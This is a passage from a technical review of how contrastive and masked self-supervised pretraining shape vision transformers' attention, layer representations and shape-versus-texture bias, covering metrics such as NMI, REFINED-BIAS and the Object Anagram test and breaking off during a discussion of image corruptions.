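A second measure, normalized mutual information (NMI), describes how much a head's attention depends on which patch is asking. Park and colleagues treat each patch as an equally likely query, so $p(q)=1/N$, and define the joint distribution of query and key positions as $p(q,k)=\pi(k\mid q)\,p(q)$. Then

$$\text{NMI}=\frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the two positions and $H$ is the entropy of each. If all patches have the same attention map, knowing the query says nothing about the key, and NMI is 0. If each patch attends to one patch of its own, NMI is 1.

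Attention distance and NMI can vary independently, as some simple patterns on a 14 by 14 grid of 16-pixel patches show:

| Where each patch attends | Attention distance (pixels) | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| Only to itself | 0 | 1 |
| Evenly within its own quarter of the image | 58 | 0.26 |
| Evenly within one central block of 4 by 4 patches | 88 | 0 |
| Evenly over the whole image | 116.5 | 0 |
| Only to the patch opposite it, through the image's centre | 171 | 1 |

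A long distance can therefore come from attention to a specific far-off patch, from attention to a central object or from averaging over everything.

Normalized mutual information (NMI) was much lower in MoCo v3's later layers than in SimMIM's. Across heads, the attention maps for two patches in different parts of the image were almost identical and showed the same object. Park and colleagues call this "attention collapse into homogeneity". It did not occur in every layer. Attention in MoCo v3's third layer was local, and a few of its heads had an NMI close to 1.

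Collapse also occurs in supervised networks. Xie and colleagues compared the attention maps of different heads within each layer. The maps were nearly identical in the last three layers of both MoCo v3 and the supervised network, while SimMIM's heads stayed diverse in every layer. Like contrastive learning, supervised training applies its loss to a summary of the whole image, so this result fits the idea that collapse depends on where the loss is applied.

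The prediction target seems to matter too. In *Hybrid Distillation*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained new ViTs to reproduce the features of a supervised network or of CLIP. With no decoder or a linear one, the new network's attention collapsed in the last layers, as its teacher's did. Adding attention layers as a decoder made the encoder more diverse, and the collapsed attention appeared in the decoder instead. They then hid patches and trained the network to predict the teacher's features for them, using a linear decoder as in SimMIM. This produced no more diversity than copying the features directly. They conclude that the diversity of masked networks comes mainly from low-level targets such as pixels, and that masking alone does not produce it.

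### What collapse costs

If all patches in a layer collect the same information, the layer does little to distinguish the patches from each other. Park and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the outputs of different heads, between representations before and after attention, and between tokens at different positions. In the later layers, all three were higher in MoCo v3 than in SimMIM. Going from ViT-Small to ViT-Base, which has more heads, made SimMIM's heads more diverse but hardly changed MoCo v3's. Going from ViT-Base to the deeper ViT-Large mostly added redundant layers to MoCo v3.

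Park and colleagues use this to explain why masked networks improve more with size and do better at dense prediction tasks such as object detection, which need an answer for each part of the image. The evidence on size is weaker than the rest because they trained the ViT-Small and ViT-Large networks for only 100 epochs and, due to memory limits, trained ViT-Large with a quarter of the usual batch size. A smaller batch gives a contrastive loss fewer negative examples, so it may have put MoCo v3 at a disadvantage.

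Park and colleagues found more direct support by restricting MoCo v3's attention to a window around each patch. As the window shrank, linear probing accuracy fell and fine-tuning accuracy rose. Global attention thus seems to help a network produce a summary that a linear classifier can use, but to make the network adapt less well during fine-tuning.

Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Objectives Matter*, tested object detection with frozen ViT-Base networks on COCO, a set of photographs with labelled objects. Scores are average precision, where higher is better:

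| Network | All objects | Large objects | Small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 30.25 | 39.93 | 18.69 |
| MoCo v3 | 28.75 | 40.21 | 15.49 |
| DINO, without small crops | 29.97 | 40.82 | 17.55 |

MAE's advantage is largest for small objects and disappears for large ones, as expected if its features are more local. But the standard DINO, which trains on both small and large crops, did better than MAE overall. The disadvantage of a joint-embedding loss therefore depends partly on the views it compares.

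### The spread of tokens and of images

Collapsed attention should move an image's tokens together without spreading them out. To check this, Park and colleagues put an image's 196 tokens into a matrix, one row per token, and computed its singular values. These measure how widely the tokens spread along a set of perpendicular directions, from the widest to the narrowest. They tracked the 64th and 128th values through the network on a logarithmic scale, relative to the largest.

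MoCo v3's layers barely increased these values and sometimes reduced them. SimMIM's layers increased them, except for the last few, which reduced them. Park and colleagues then averaged the tokens of each image into one vector and repeated the calculation across the validation set to measure how spread out the images were. This time the values increased greatly in MoCo v3 and hardly at all in SimMIM.

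MoCo v3 separates images from one another while keeping the tokens of each image close together, which explains why a linear classifier works well on its features. Because the singular values are relative, they describe how evenly the tokens spread across directions and would not change if the whole distribution doubled in size. Park and colleagues also measured absolute values and found that MoCo v3's first layer, unlike the later layers, compresses both tokens and images into a tight cluster.

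Like Huang and colleagues' theorem, these results don't distinguish shape from texture, since a network that recorded only fur colour could produce them too.

### Token-map frequency is not image frequency

The claim about frequency rests on a Fourier analysis of the tokens. Each of the 768 numbers in a token forms its own 14 by 14 map, with one value per patch. The Fourier transform splits such a map into waves with $u$ cycles across the grid and $v$ cycles down it. Following Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, the analysis compares the amplitude $A$ at the two ends of the diagonal:

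$$\Delta=\log A(7,7)-\log A(0,0)$$

$A(7,7)$ is the strength of a pattern that alternates at every step in both directions, like a checkerboard. $A(0,0)$ is the strength of the constant part, which is proportional to the average token. Park and colleagues found lower values of Δ in MoCo v3 than in SimMIM.

But the highest frequency in a token map is only 7 cycles per image, while the image itself can contain frequencies up to 112. At 7 cycles per image, each cycle spans 32 pixels, or two patches, which is closer to the size of an animal's head or leg than to the scale of its fur. A high Δ therefore shows that neighbouring tokens differ, but does not establish why.

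In an image filled with vertical stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, or 56 cycles per image, every patch contains the same four cycles, so all the tokens start out identical except for their position vectors. The image is pure fine texture, but its content adds only a constant to the token map. A plain dark object on a plain light background has no texture, but its tokens change abruptly at the outline, so by this measure the outline contributes more high frequency than the stripes do.

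A token can still contain fine detail, but detecting it takes a different measurement. *ResVision* (2026) reports one for the image encoder of a vision-language model, where each final token covers 32 by 32 pixels. The measurement is the highest frequency at which a linear map can recover half of a pattern's variance from the token. This limit was 16 cycles per token after the initial patch projection, the most that 32 pixels can hold, but only 0.77 after the full encoder. Shifting a two-cycle pattern by half a wavelength, which swaps its light and dark bands, also barely changed the final token.

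Even this result doesn't show that the encoder lost the texture. Stripes with light and dark swapped are still the same texture, and a token could record that fine stripes are present without recording where each one lies. We would learn much more about texture from running both kinds of test on MoCo v3 and SimMIM than we do from Δ.

Another weakness of Δ is that attention collapse lowers it automatically. If a layer adds the same vector to all 196 tokens, only $A(0,0)$ can change. If $A(0,0)$ doubles, Δ falls by ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the differences between tokens are unchanged. The Fourier result therefore largely duplicates the NMI result and should not count as independent evidence.

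Attention also averages tokens with positive weights, which tends to smooth the map. Park and Kim found that attention layers usually reduce high frequencies in a ViT, while the small networks between them amplify them. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) treats self-attention as a low-pass filter in the strict sense that applying it repeatedly leaves only the constant part.

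Other work shows that the frequency content of token maps is only loosely related to the properties researchers infer from it. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) describes a modified MAE with both a longer attention distance and more high-frequency token content than the original, so more global attention does not always come with a smoother map. According to *Spec²R* (2026), DINO's token maps follow objects more closely with each layer, while DeiT-III, a supervised ViT, gradually adds high-frequency variation that does not follow object boundaries. The paper treats this variation as noise, so high-frequency content may indicate noise as well as texture or detail.

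Researchers have linked frequency to shape and texture since at least Park and Kim, who added noise of different frequencies to images. They found that ViTs were more vulnerable to low-frequency noise and ResNets to high-frequency noise, and they identified low frequencies with shape and high frequencies with texture. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for frequencies in the image, but it does not apply to frequencies in the token map. Evidence for the texture half of the hypothesis therefore has to come from experiments that change the images.

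### Which layers hold class information

Park and colleagues also trained a separate linear classifier on the output of each layer. SimMIM was more accurate than MoCo v3 in the early layers but less accurate in the later ones. MoCo v3's accuracy rose with depth, while SimMIM's peaked before the last layer and then fell. SimMIM's highest accuracy was below MoCo v3's.

The fall at the end comes from SimMIM's shallow prediction head, which requires the final tokens to be close to pixel values already. The last layers therefore act as a decoder, turning general features back into a description of each patch. This also explains why the spread of SimMIM's tokens and the high-frequency content of its token maps drop in the same layers, even though attention there is still local.

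Park and colleagues ran MAE's encoder and its separate decoder on complete images and found that the later encoder layers, apart from the last, did not lose high token-map frequencies as SimMIM's did. MAE's NMI was lower than SimMIM's in the later encoder layers and higher in the decoder, which suggests that the decoder fills in patches from their neighbours. The decoder also had lower token-map frequencies than the encoder, which they link to MAE's blurry reconstructions.

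BEiT has no separate decoder either, and Walmer and colleagues saw the same effect there. They classified each image by its 20 nearest neighbours in feature space. Shekhar and colleagues compared linear probes on the final class token with probes on the class tokens of all layers together. All the networks in the table are ViT-Base, and the figures are ImageNet accuracy in per cent:

| Network | Nearest neighbours, best layer | Linear probe, final layer | Linear probe, all layers |
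|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 76.1 (layer 12) | 77.8 | 77.2 |
| MoCo v3 | 71.6 (layer 12) | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| MAE | 45.2 (layer 12) | 67.7 | 70.1 |
| BEiT | 26.8 (layer 8) | – | – |

The extra layers help only MAE, which suggests that its class information is spread across depth. The gap between MAE and the joint-embedding networks is much smaller with a trained probe than with nearest neighbours, so part of the gap reflects how easily each evaluation method can extract class information from the features.

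A separate decoder does not fully solve the problem in larger networks. Walmer and colleagues compared layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is high when two layers represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. In BEiT, MAE-Large and MAE-Huge, the late layers were more similar to the early layers than to the middle ones, as if the network were returning to local detail. MAE-Base did not show this pattern. *ViT-Split* (2025) also finds two groups of layers in MAE-Large and a similar division in DINOv2, where it interprets the later group as a decoder for the training task. Both families may therefore have late layers that specialize in the pretraining task.

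CKA comparisons give mixed results on how different the families are. Shekhar and colleagues compared all layers and found MoCo v3 and DINO very similar to each other and both very different from MAE, mainly in the attention and normalization layers. Walmer and colleagues compared only the final outputs and found MAE's patch tokens highly similar to those of both joint-embedding networks. These findings are compatible, because two networks can reach similar outputs through different intermediate steps, but they are a reason not to describe the families as opposites.

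Shekhar and colleagues also examined MSN, which masks patches but trains with a joint-embedding loss. Its features resembled those of MoCo v3 and DINO more than those of MAE. In this case, the loss influenced the features more than the masking did.

### DINOv2 and DINOv3

The pattern across depth is less simple in newer networks. *Growing to See* (2026) measured attention distance and NMI across the layers of a normally trained DINOv3. Attention was most local around layer 11, where NMI also peaked. Over much of the remaining network, attention became more global and NMI generally fell. Walmer and colleagues found the same pattern in DINO and MoCo v3, but with the local stage earlier in the network.

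Global attention in the late layers seems to cause some loss of spatial information. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that in its largest network, with 7 billion parameters, classification improved smoothly from layer to layer, while depth estimation, tracking and the matching of points on 3D objects were best around layer 32. Performance on those three tasks declined only slightly after that, and the final layer remained a good default.

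*Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) measures how many dimensions a linear probe needs to recover geometric information. In DINOv2, eight dimensions worked almost as well as the full features up to layer 11, but not from about layer 12 on. In MAE, eight were too few at every depth. The study suggests that predicting pixels preserves fine textures, which disperse the geometric signal. This explanation would support the hypothesis, but the probe measures only the dispersal, not its cause.

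### What fine-tuning changes

Most of these differences shrink after fine-tuning on labels. Park and colleagues found that fine-tuning considerably lowered NMI in SimMIM's later layers and shifted those layers towards lower token-map frequencies. MoCo v3 still had lower values on both measures, but by a smaller margin.

Park and colleagues reset some of the pretrained layers to random values before fine-tuning. Resetting early layers hurt SimMIM more than MoCo v3, and resetting late layers hurt MoCo v3 more. They ran this experiment only once per setting, and some of the differences were small.

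Fine-tuning changes MAE in a similar way. Shekhar and colleagues found that a fine-tuned MAE became highly similar to a MoCo v3 network that had only been pretrained. The attention and normalization layers, which had differed most before fine-tuning, became the most similar. Adding intermediate layers to a linear probe no longer helped, because fine-tuning had moved the class information into the final layer. Measurements on a pretrained masked network are thus a poor guide to how the fine-tuned network processes images, especially in its later layers.

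### A conflicting report on MAE

Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri reported in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (February 2026) that MAE attends globally from the first layer to the last. They measured a ViT-Base MAE on 100 images from ten ImageNet classes and found attention distances of about 80 to 120 pixels in all heads and layers, even with no patches hidden. They attributed this to the heavy masking during pretraining.

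The findings seem to conflict partly because the studies use different baselines. Shrivastava and colleagues compared MAE with a published plot of a supervised ViT whose early layers are partly local, and did not measure a contrastive network. MAE could be more global than that supervised ViT in the early layers and still be more local than MoCo v3 in the late ones, where Park and colleagues found the largest gap. Walmer and colleagues also found early global attention in all six of their networks, so it isn't unique to MAE.

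But the baseline doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies, because they disagree about MAE itself. Walmer and colleagues measured a ViT-Base MAE too, and found both local and global heads in its later layers. A head that attends mainly to an adjacent patch has an attention distance of around 16 pixels, far below the minimum of 80 that Shrivastava and colleagues report. This may be because the studies calculate the distance differently. Park and colleagues also found shorter distances in MAE than in contrastive networks, so on balance the evidence favours a mixture of local and global heads.

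The range of 80 to 120 pixels is also hard to interpret. Attention spread evenly over the image would give 116.5 pixels, so a head near the top of the range may do little more than average over the image. NMI would show whether different patches attend to different places, but Shrivastava and colleagues do not report it.

Shrivastava and colleagues' second finding, that class structure grows with depth, conflicts less with earlier work. In two-dimensional plots of the features, clusters for the ten classes began to separate around layers 9 and 10 for the class token, the average of the patch tokens and even individual patch tokens. To measure the separation, they collected the patch tokens of 50 images per class and found the main directions in which each class varies. The smallest angle between the directions of two classes generally grew from layer to layer.

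This agrees with the nearest-neighbour results, where MAE did best in its last layer. It also fits Park and colleagues' account, because they found the late drop in accuracy in SimMIM, which has to decode inside the encoder. MAE does develop class structure without labels, though much less of it is easy to read than in DINO or MoCo v3. The angles don't show which visual cues separate the classes. Several of the ten classes are dog breeds, which a network could tell apart by coat, outline or both.

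## Tests of shape against texture

To test whether a network recognises a cat by its outline or its fur, researchers change one cue in the image, keep the other, and record how the network's predictions change.

### Making the test images

Style transfer relies on a CNN that has already learned to classify photographs. Each layer of the CNN produces a set of feature maps, which record how strongly each feature responds at each position. These maps serve as the description of an image's content. To describe its style, the method multiplies two maps position by position and adds up the results:

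$$G_{ab}=\sum_{p}A_a(p)\,A_b(p)$$

Here $A_a(p)$ is the response of feature $a$ at position $p$. The table of all these sums, called the Gram matrix, records which features occur together but not where. If features $a$ and $b$ both respond with strength 1 at the same three positions and nowhere else, $G_{ab}$ is 3 no matter where those positions are. To put elephant skin on a cat, the program adjusts the pixels of a new image until its feature maps resemble those of the cat photograph and its Gram matrices resemble those of the skin.

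The standard cue-conflict set, built by Geirhos and colleagues, uses only 160 shape images (ten per category) and 48 texture images (three per category) across its 16 categories.

Stylized ImageNet, from the same group, consists of ImageNet photographs rendered in the style of random paintings. It was made with AdaIN, a faster method that matches only the mean and standard deviation of each feature map. Unlike the texture in a cue-conflict image, a painting's brushwork does not suggest a wrong category, so accuracy on these images measures how well a network recognizes objects when their texture is altered.

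### Why shape bias can rise

Suppose three networks each classify 1,000 cue-conflict images, with these invented results:

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 500 | 200 | 37.5% |
| B | 300 | 100 | 600 | 75% |
| C | 600 | 200 | 200 | 75% |

B's shape bias is twice A's, although both recognise the same number of shapes, because B is worse at recognising textures. C recognises twice as many shapes as B but has the same shape bias.

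Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the test images for a large CLIP network. The blur was 2.5 pixels wide, which halves the strength of patterns at about 17 cycles per image. Shape bias rose from 60% to 96%, the human average, although the network was not retrained and so had learned nothing new about shape. Accuracy across the benchmark's 17 sets of altered images fell from 78% to 72%. They argue that blur brings the network's input closer to what people perceive in a brief glimpse.

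The background also affects measured shape bias, because style transfer covers the whole picture with the conflicting texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 networks on a version of the images with texture only inside the object. Shape bias rose substantially, although the objects' outlines were unchanged. Object size can also affect comparisons between networks. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) used unfamiliar shapes and found that most networks became less shape-biased as the shapes grew larger, but a ResNet-50 trained with DINO became more shape-biased.

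Shape bias also depends on how a network is adapted for classification. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of 59.8% for a ViT-Large CLIP model that classifies images by comparing them with written category names, and 32.1% after fine-tuning on ImageNet. A difference that large could easily hide the effect of the pretraining objective.

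### Contrastive and masked networks on stylised images

Park and colleagues tested their texture claim on Stylized ImageNet. They trained linear classifiers on frozen MoCo v3 and SimMIM networks and compared them with a supervised ViT. MoCo v3 was more shape-biased than the supervised network, and SimMIM was less so. The paper plots these results without giving exact scores.

MoCo v3 was still ahead of SimMIM after fine-tuning, but by much less. Fine-tuning used strong augmentation, including distorted colours and blends of two images, while the linear probes did not. This gave both networks the same additional training to avoid relying on simple surface cues.

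The linear probe may also have exaggerated SimMIM's texture bias. SimMIM's last layers act as a decoder, so a probe on the final layer tests the part of the network closest to its reconstruction task. Probing the best layer of each network would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of layer.

In a similar comparison on cue-conflict images, Kong and Zhang found that the supervised ViT had the lowest shape bias, MAE had a somewhat higher one, and MoCo v3 had the highest. Longer pretraining moved masked networks towards texture. In both studies, MoCo v3 relied more on shape than masked networks did, but the studies' results differ on whether masked pretraining makes a ViT more texture-biased than supervised training does.

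The reconstruction target may explain some of the disagreement. *A Unified View of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports that masked image modeling tends to increase shape bias, but its method predicts the features of contrastive networks, so the increase could come from those networks. *PixMIM* (2023) raises the shape bias of MAE by removing high frequencies from the pixels the model has to predict.

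### Measuring shape and texture separately

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, March 2026) argues that cue-conflict images are unreliable. The style transfer used to make them defines shape and texture by a CNN's internal features, which may not match what people mean by those words. Some textures contain visible outlines, and some shapes disappear under the texture. In one study, 22 participants identified the shape in 78% of cases but the texture in only 42%. The very high shape bias measured in humans may therefore be partly due to textures they can't identify.

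The usual scoring also considers only the benchmark's own categories, even when a network can choose among 1,000. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, but only "cat" is a benchmark category, the scoring counts "cat" as its answer. For CNNs trained on ImageNet, this restriction raises accuracy on the shape cue from 4% to 20%, and on the texture cue from 21% to 30%.

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which tests shape and texture in separate images. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. To make a shape image, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object and shuffles them. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

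The score depends on the position of the right answer in the network's full ranking of categories:

$$S=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rank of the correct category for image $i$. If the correct categories for three images rank 1st, 2nd and 100th, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Each network gets one score for shape and one for texture. Shape preference is the shape score divided by the sum of the two scores.

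BagNets, CNNs whose features each cover only a small square of the image, provide a basic check of the measure. The version with 33-pixel squares scored 0.80 for texture and 0.24 for shape, as expected of a network without access to large-scale shape.

The next table compares four ResNet-50 networks. Kim and colleagues group DINO with contrastive learning, although it uses self-distillation.

| Pretraining | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape score | Texture score | Shape preference |
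|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 22.2% | 0.563 | 0.568 | 0.50 |
| MoCo v3 | 30.9% | 0.611 | 0.441 | 0.58 |
| SimCLR v2 | 25.3% | 0.587 | 0.430 | 0.58 |
| DINO | 16.4% | 0.671 | 0.531 | 0.56 |

The supervised ResNet-50, long the standard example of a texture-biased network, is almost evenly balanced between shape and texture on the new test. The three joint-embedding networks are significantly more shape-biased than ResNet-50 on this test (p = 0.009), but the difference is not significant on cue-conflict images (p = 0.684). DINO has the lowest shape bias of the four networks on cue-conflict images but the highest shape score on the new test.

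In MoCo v3 and SimCLR v2, contrastive training produces the preference mostly by reducing sensitivity to texture. MoCo v3's texture score is 0.13 lower than the supervised network's, while its shape score is only 0.05 higher. The pattern is stronger in SimCLR v2. DINO's preference comes mostly from greater sensitivity to shape, with a shape score 0.11 higher than the supervised network's and a texture score 0.04 lower.

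The significance test covers only three joint-embedding networks, all CNNs, so it does not show whether the result holds for ViTs. The difference also disappeared (p = 0.707) when Kim and colleagues used categories without a clearly dominant cue. They validated the benchmark partly by checking that it gave the results they expected, including a shape preference after contrastive training, so it is weaker as independent evidence of that preference.

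The cues also no longer compete in REFINED-BIAS. A network could recognise both shuffled fur and white outlines well and still classify by the fur when the two disagree. REFINED-BIAS is therefore better for measuring which cues a network can recognise, while a cue-conflict test comes closer to measuring which one it relies on.

Using linear probes on larger models, Kim and colleagues found a significant shape preference in three DINOv2 networks, on both REFINED-BIAS and cue-conflict images. They report significance levels for these networks but not the preference scores. Their comparison does not include MAE, BEiT, SimMIM or DINOv3.

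### Sensitivity to the arrangement of parts

A network can ignore texture without recognising an object's overall form, for example by relying on an eye or an ear. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, tested whether features reflect the arrangement of a whole image. For each of 2,400 photographs, they started from random noise and generated two images that matched the photograph's Gram matrices. These images have the photograph's local patterns but not its layout.

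The network turns each of the three images into a feature vector, and its answer is the image whose vector differs most from the other two. Random guessing would pick the photograph a third of the time. The test needs no classifier, so it is useful for networks trained without labels.

| Network or group | Photograph picked out |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on stylised images | 52.6% |
| ViT-Base, supervised | 54.8% |
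| ResNet-50, supervised | 69.4% |
| ViT-Base, DINO | 74.9% |
| Humans | 85.5% |
| ViT-Base, MAE | 93.7% |

MAE's result suggests that masked networks capture more than local texture, because the images in each trial share their texture statistics and MAE still separates them better than people do. However, the test does not require a network to recognise an object. Both altered images are also synthetic, so a network could pick out the photograph by detecting traces of synthesis, and MAE's sensitivity to fine detail might help it do that. The supervised ViTs are another reason for caution, since the small one scored 70.9% and the larger ViT-Base only 54.8%.

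The low score of the ResNet-50 trained on stylised images shows that resistance to texture changes is a separate ability from detecting rearrangement. Wen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 to tell intact images from rearranged ones, which raised its score on the arrangement test to 98.6% but left its accuracy on stylised images at about 25%. Lu, Thorat and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), using scenes whose elements form a larger hidden shape. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images identified the hidden shape in only 14.3% of cases, and its features still grouped the images by scene.

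MAE may score high because its tokens retain information about their position in the image. Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a patch's position from its token. This was easy throughout MAE but became much harder in the deeper layers of a supervised ViT. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that DINOv2 also preserves the two-dimensional layout of the patch grid through all its layers, while in a supervised ViT the layout has collapsed almost to a line by layer 5. MAE and DINOv2 both train on masked patches, which rewards retaining position. This could be why both models preserve it, though neither study isolates the effect of masking.

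### The Object Anagram test

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that requires a network to name objects from the arrangement of their parts. The test has 72 pairs of pictures, and both pictures in a pair are made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Because local texture is the same in both pictures, a network that used only local texture couldn't name both objects correctly.

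A diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, produces the pairs. At each step, the model estimates the noise twice, once for the current picture with the wolf as the goal and once for its shuffled version with the elephant as the goal. The program moves the second estimate back into the original arrangement, adds it to the first, and uses the sum to update the picture. The pieces gradually come to fit both animals.

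The configural shape score (CSS) counts a pair only if the network names both animals correctly:

$$\text{CSS}=\frac{\text{pairs with both answers correct}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Random guessing among the nine possible animals gives a score of $1/9^2$, or about 1.2%. Ignoring texture does not raise the score. A network that answers "wolf" to both pictures scores zero.

| Network | CSS | Pairs correct, out of 72 |
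|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 16.67% | 12 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 23.61% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 61.11% | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 77.78% | 56 |

SigLIP learns to match images with text. Its ImageNet accuracy is slightly below that of the supervised ViT (75.0% vs. 76.4%), so general accuracy can't explain its lead. CSS counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right, which enlarges the differences between networks. If a network's errors on the two pictures were independent, a CSS of 23.61% would correspond to 49% accuracy on single pictures, and 61.11% to 78%. With only 72 pairs, differences of a few points are weak evidence.

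Across all 86 networks, CSS and shape bias have a correlation of 0.64. Training on stylised images, adversarial training and keeping most of a network's units inactive all increase shape bias but barely change CSS. In these networks, CSS also predicts robustness to noise better than shape bias does.

The set includes MAE and BEiT, but Doshi and colleagues show these two networks' scores only as bars in a chart. The top group they describe is DINOv2 and networks trained with text. The set does not include MoCo v3, SimMIM, the original DINO or DINOv3, so it can't directly test the pair of networks behind the hypothesis.

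### Attention and local features in the anagram test

To find out how DINOv2 solves the anagrams, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one layer at a time. Each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps of itself in one condition, and only to patches farther away in the other. The class token could always attend to everything.

CSS fell sharply when only nearby patches were available, especially when the restriction applied to a middle layer, but it hardly changed when only distant patches were available. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches, though its score also started lower and so could not fall as far.

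These results support a link between long-range attention and shape recognition, but the two conditions remove different amounts of information. Away from the image's edges, a radius of two steps covers 13 of DINOv2's 256 patches, so the local condition blocks about 95% of the patches and the distant condition only about 5%. A control that limits attention to 13 randomly chosen patches would show how much of the damage comes from losing long-range attention and how much from losing most of the input.

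The strongest effect also occurs in the middle layers, whereas Park and colleagues found that attention in MoCo v3 and SimMIM differs most in the later layers. Collapsed long-range attention, as in MoCo v3, would also do little to relate individual parts to one another.

A network might instead solve the anagrams by using small patterns at the seams between pieces, which do change with the arrangement. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets, whose features cover at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels, enough to span a seam but not to relate distant pieces. These networks scored 2.78%, 1.38% and 5.5% respectively, or two, one and four pairs out of 72. The largest BagNet reaches 61% accuracy on ImageNet, so local features can support ordinary classification but are of little use here. BagNets may also have scored low because they have trouble with painted animals in general.

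### Why the anagram scores do not isolate the objective

The networks differ in much more than their training loss. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, about a hundred times as many as in ImageNet, and SigLIP was trained on image-text pairs. The anagrams are paintings on a grey background, so a network with broader training data may have an advantage regardless of how well it uses arrangement.

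DINOv2 also combines joint embedding with a masked-patch loss. EVA-CLIP, which also scores high, starts from a network trained to predict the features of hidden patches and then learns to match images with text. The high scores of these two families could therefore reflect a benefit from masking, from comparing whole images, or from both.

The classifiers also differ. Doshi and colleagues used ImageNet classifiers for MAE, BEiT, CLIP and EVA-CLIP, a linear classifier on four layers for DINOv2, and text prompts for SigLIP. A classifier that takes input from several layers can use information missing from the last one, and fine-tuning can change which cues a network relies on.

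Another experiment compares feature vectors directly, without the classifiers. In the final layers of a large EVA-CLIP network, the vectors for two pictures of different animals were no more similar when the pictures shared pieces than when they did not. In ResNet-50, shared pieces made the vectors more similar at every layer. Differences between the classifiers therefore can't explain the whole result, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the training data.

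### Which parts of the contrast hold up

The best-supported claim is that contrastive learning reduces reliance on texture. MoCo v3 shows this both as a ViT tested on stylised images and as a ResNet-50 tested on REFINED-BIAS. There is weaker evidence that contrastive learning also improves shape recognition, since the gains in shape score are small for MoCo v3 and SimCLR v2 and larger only for DINO.

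The evidence indicates that masked networks are less shape-biased than MoCo v3 when shape and texture compete, but not that they fail to represent shape. A masked network may preserve both texture and the arrangement of parts, and still have a low shape bias when the measure is a ratio between the two, because it recognises texture so well. Testing the original MoCo v3 and SimMIM networks on REFINED-BIAS and the anagrams, with the same readout for both, would show whether SimMIM's lower shape bias comes from poor shape recognition or good texture recognition.

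## Filtered images, noise, blur and reduced contrast

Filters and noise let an experimenter choose which image frequencies to remove or disturb, so they test more directly which frequencies a network uses. Tests with cue-conflict pictures and anagrams don't determine this. Filters and noise also connect the biases to robustness, because if contrastive networks use mostly low frequencies and masked networks mostly high ones, the two families should lose accuracy on different kinds of degraded photographs.

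The approach comes from Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, who compared the frequencies that a corruption changes with the frequencies that a network uses. For an image $X$ and its corrupted version $C(X)$, they took the difference between the two and measured the share of its energy at high frequencies:

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

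Here $H$ is a filter that keeps only high frequencies. A network that mostly uses low frequencies should perform well when this share is large and badly when it is small.

### What each corruption does to an image's frequencies

White noise changes every pixel independently and has the same expected power at every frequency. The power of a typical photograph falls roughly with the square of frequency, so noise drowns out fine detail long before it hides broad areas of light and dark. Take an idealised 224-pixel image that follows this rule exactly, and add noise with the same standard deviation as the image's own pixel values. At $u$ cycles per image, the ratio of image power $S$ to noise power $N$ is then

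$$\frac{S(u)}{N}\approx\left(\frac{39}{u}\right)^2$$

At 10 cycles the image has 15 times the power of the noise, at 39 they are equal, and at 100 the noise has more than six times the power of the image. Halving the noise's standard deviation moves the point of equal power to 78 cycles. Shot and impulse noise have a similar effect, since they also change each pixel almost independently.

Gaussian blur with a width of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the strength of each pattern by

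$$g(u)=e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2(u/224)^2}$$

A blur with a width of 2 pixels preserves 93% of the strength at 7 cycles per image, 29% at 28 and less than 1% at 56. The blurs in ImageNet-C differ slightly from this one. Motion blur, for instance, removes detail only along the direction of motion. But they all mainly affect high frequencies.

A network that depends on high frequencies should therefore do badly on both noise, which adds false detail, and blur, which removes real detail. A network that uses fine detail when it is available but can work without it may withstand blur even if it does badly on noise.

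Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel value $x$ towards the image's mean $m$:

$$x' = m + a\,(x-m),\qquad 0<a<1$$

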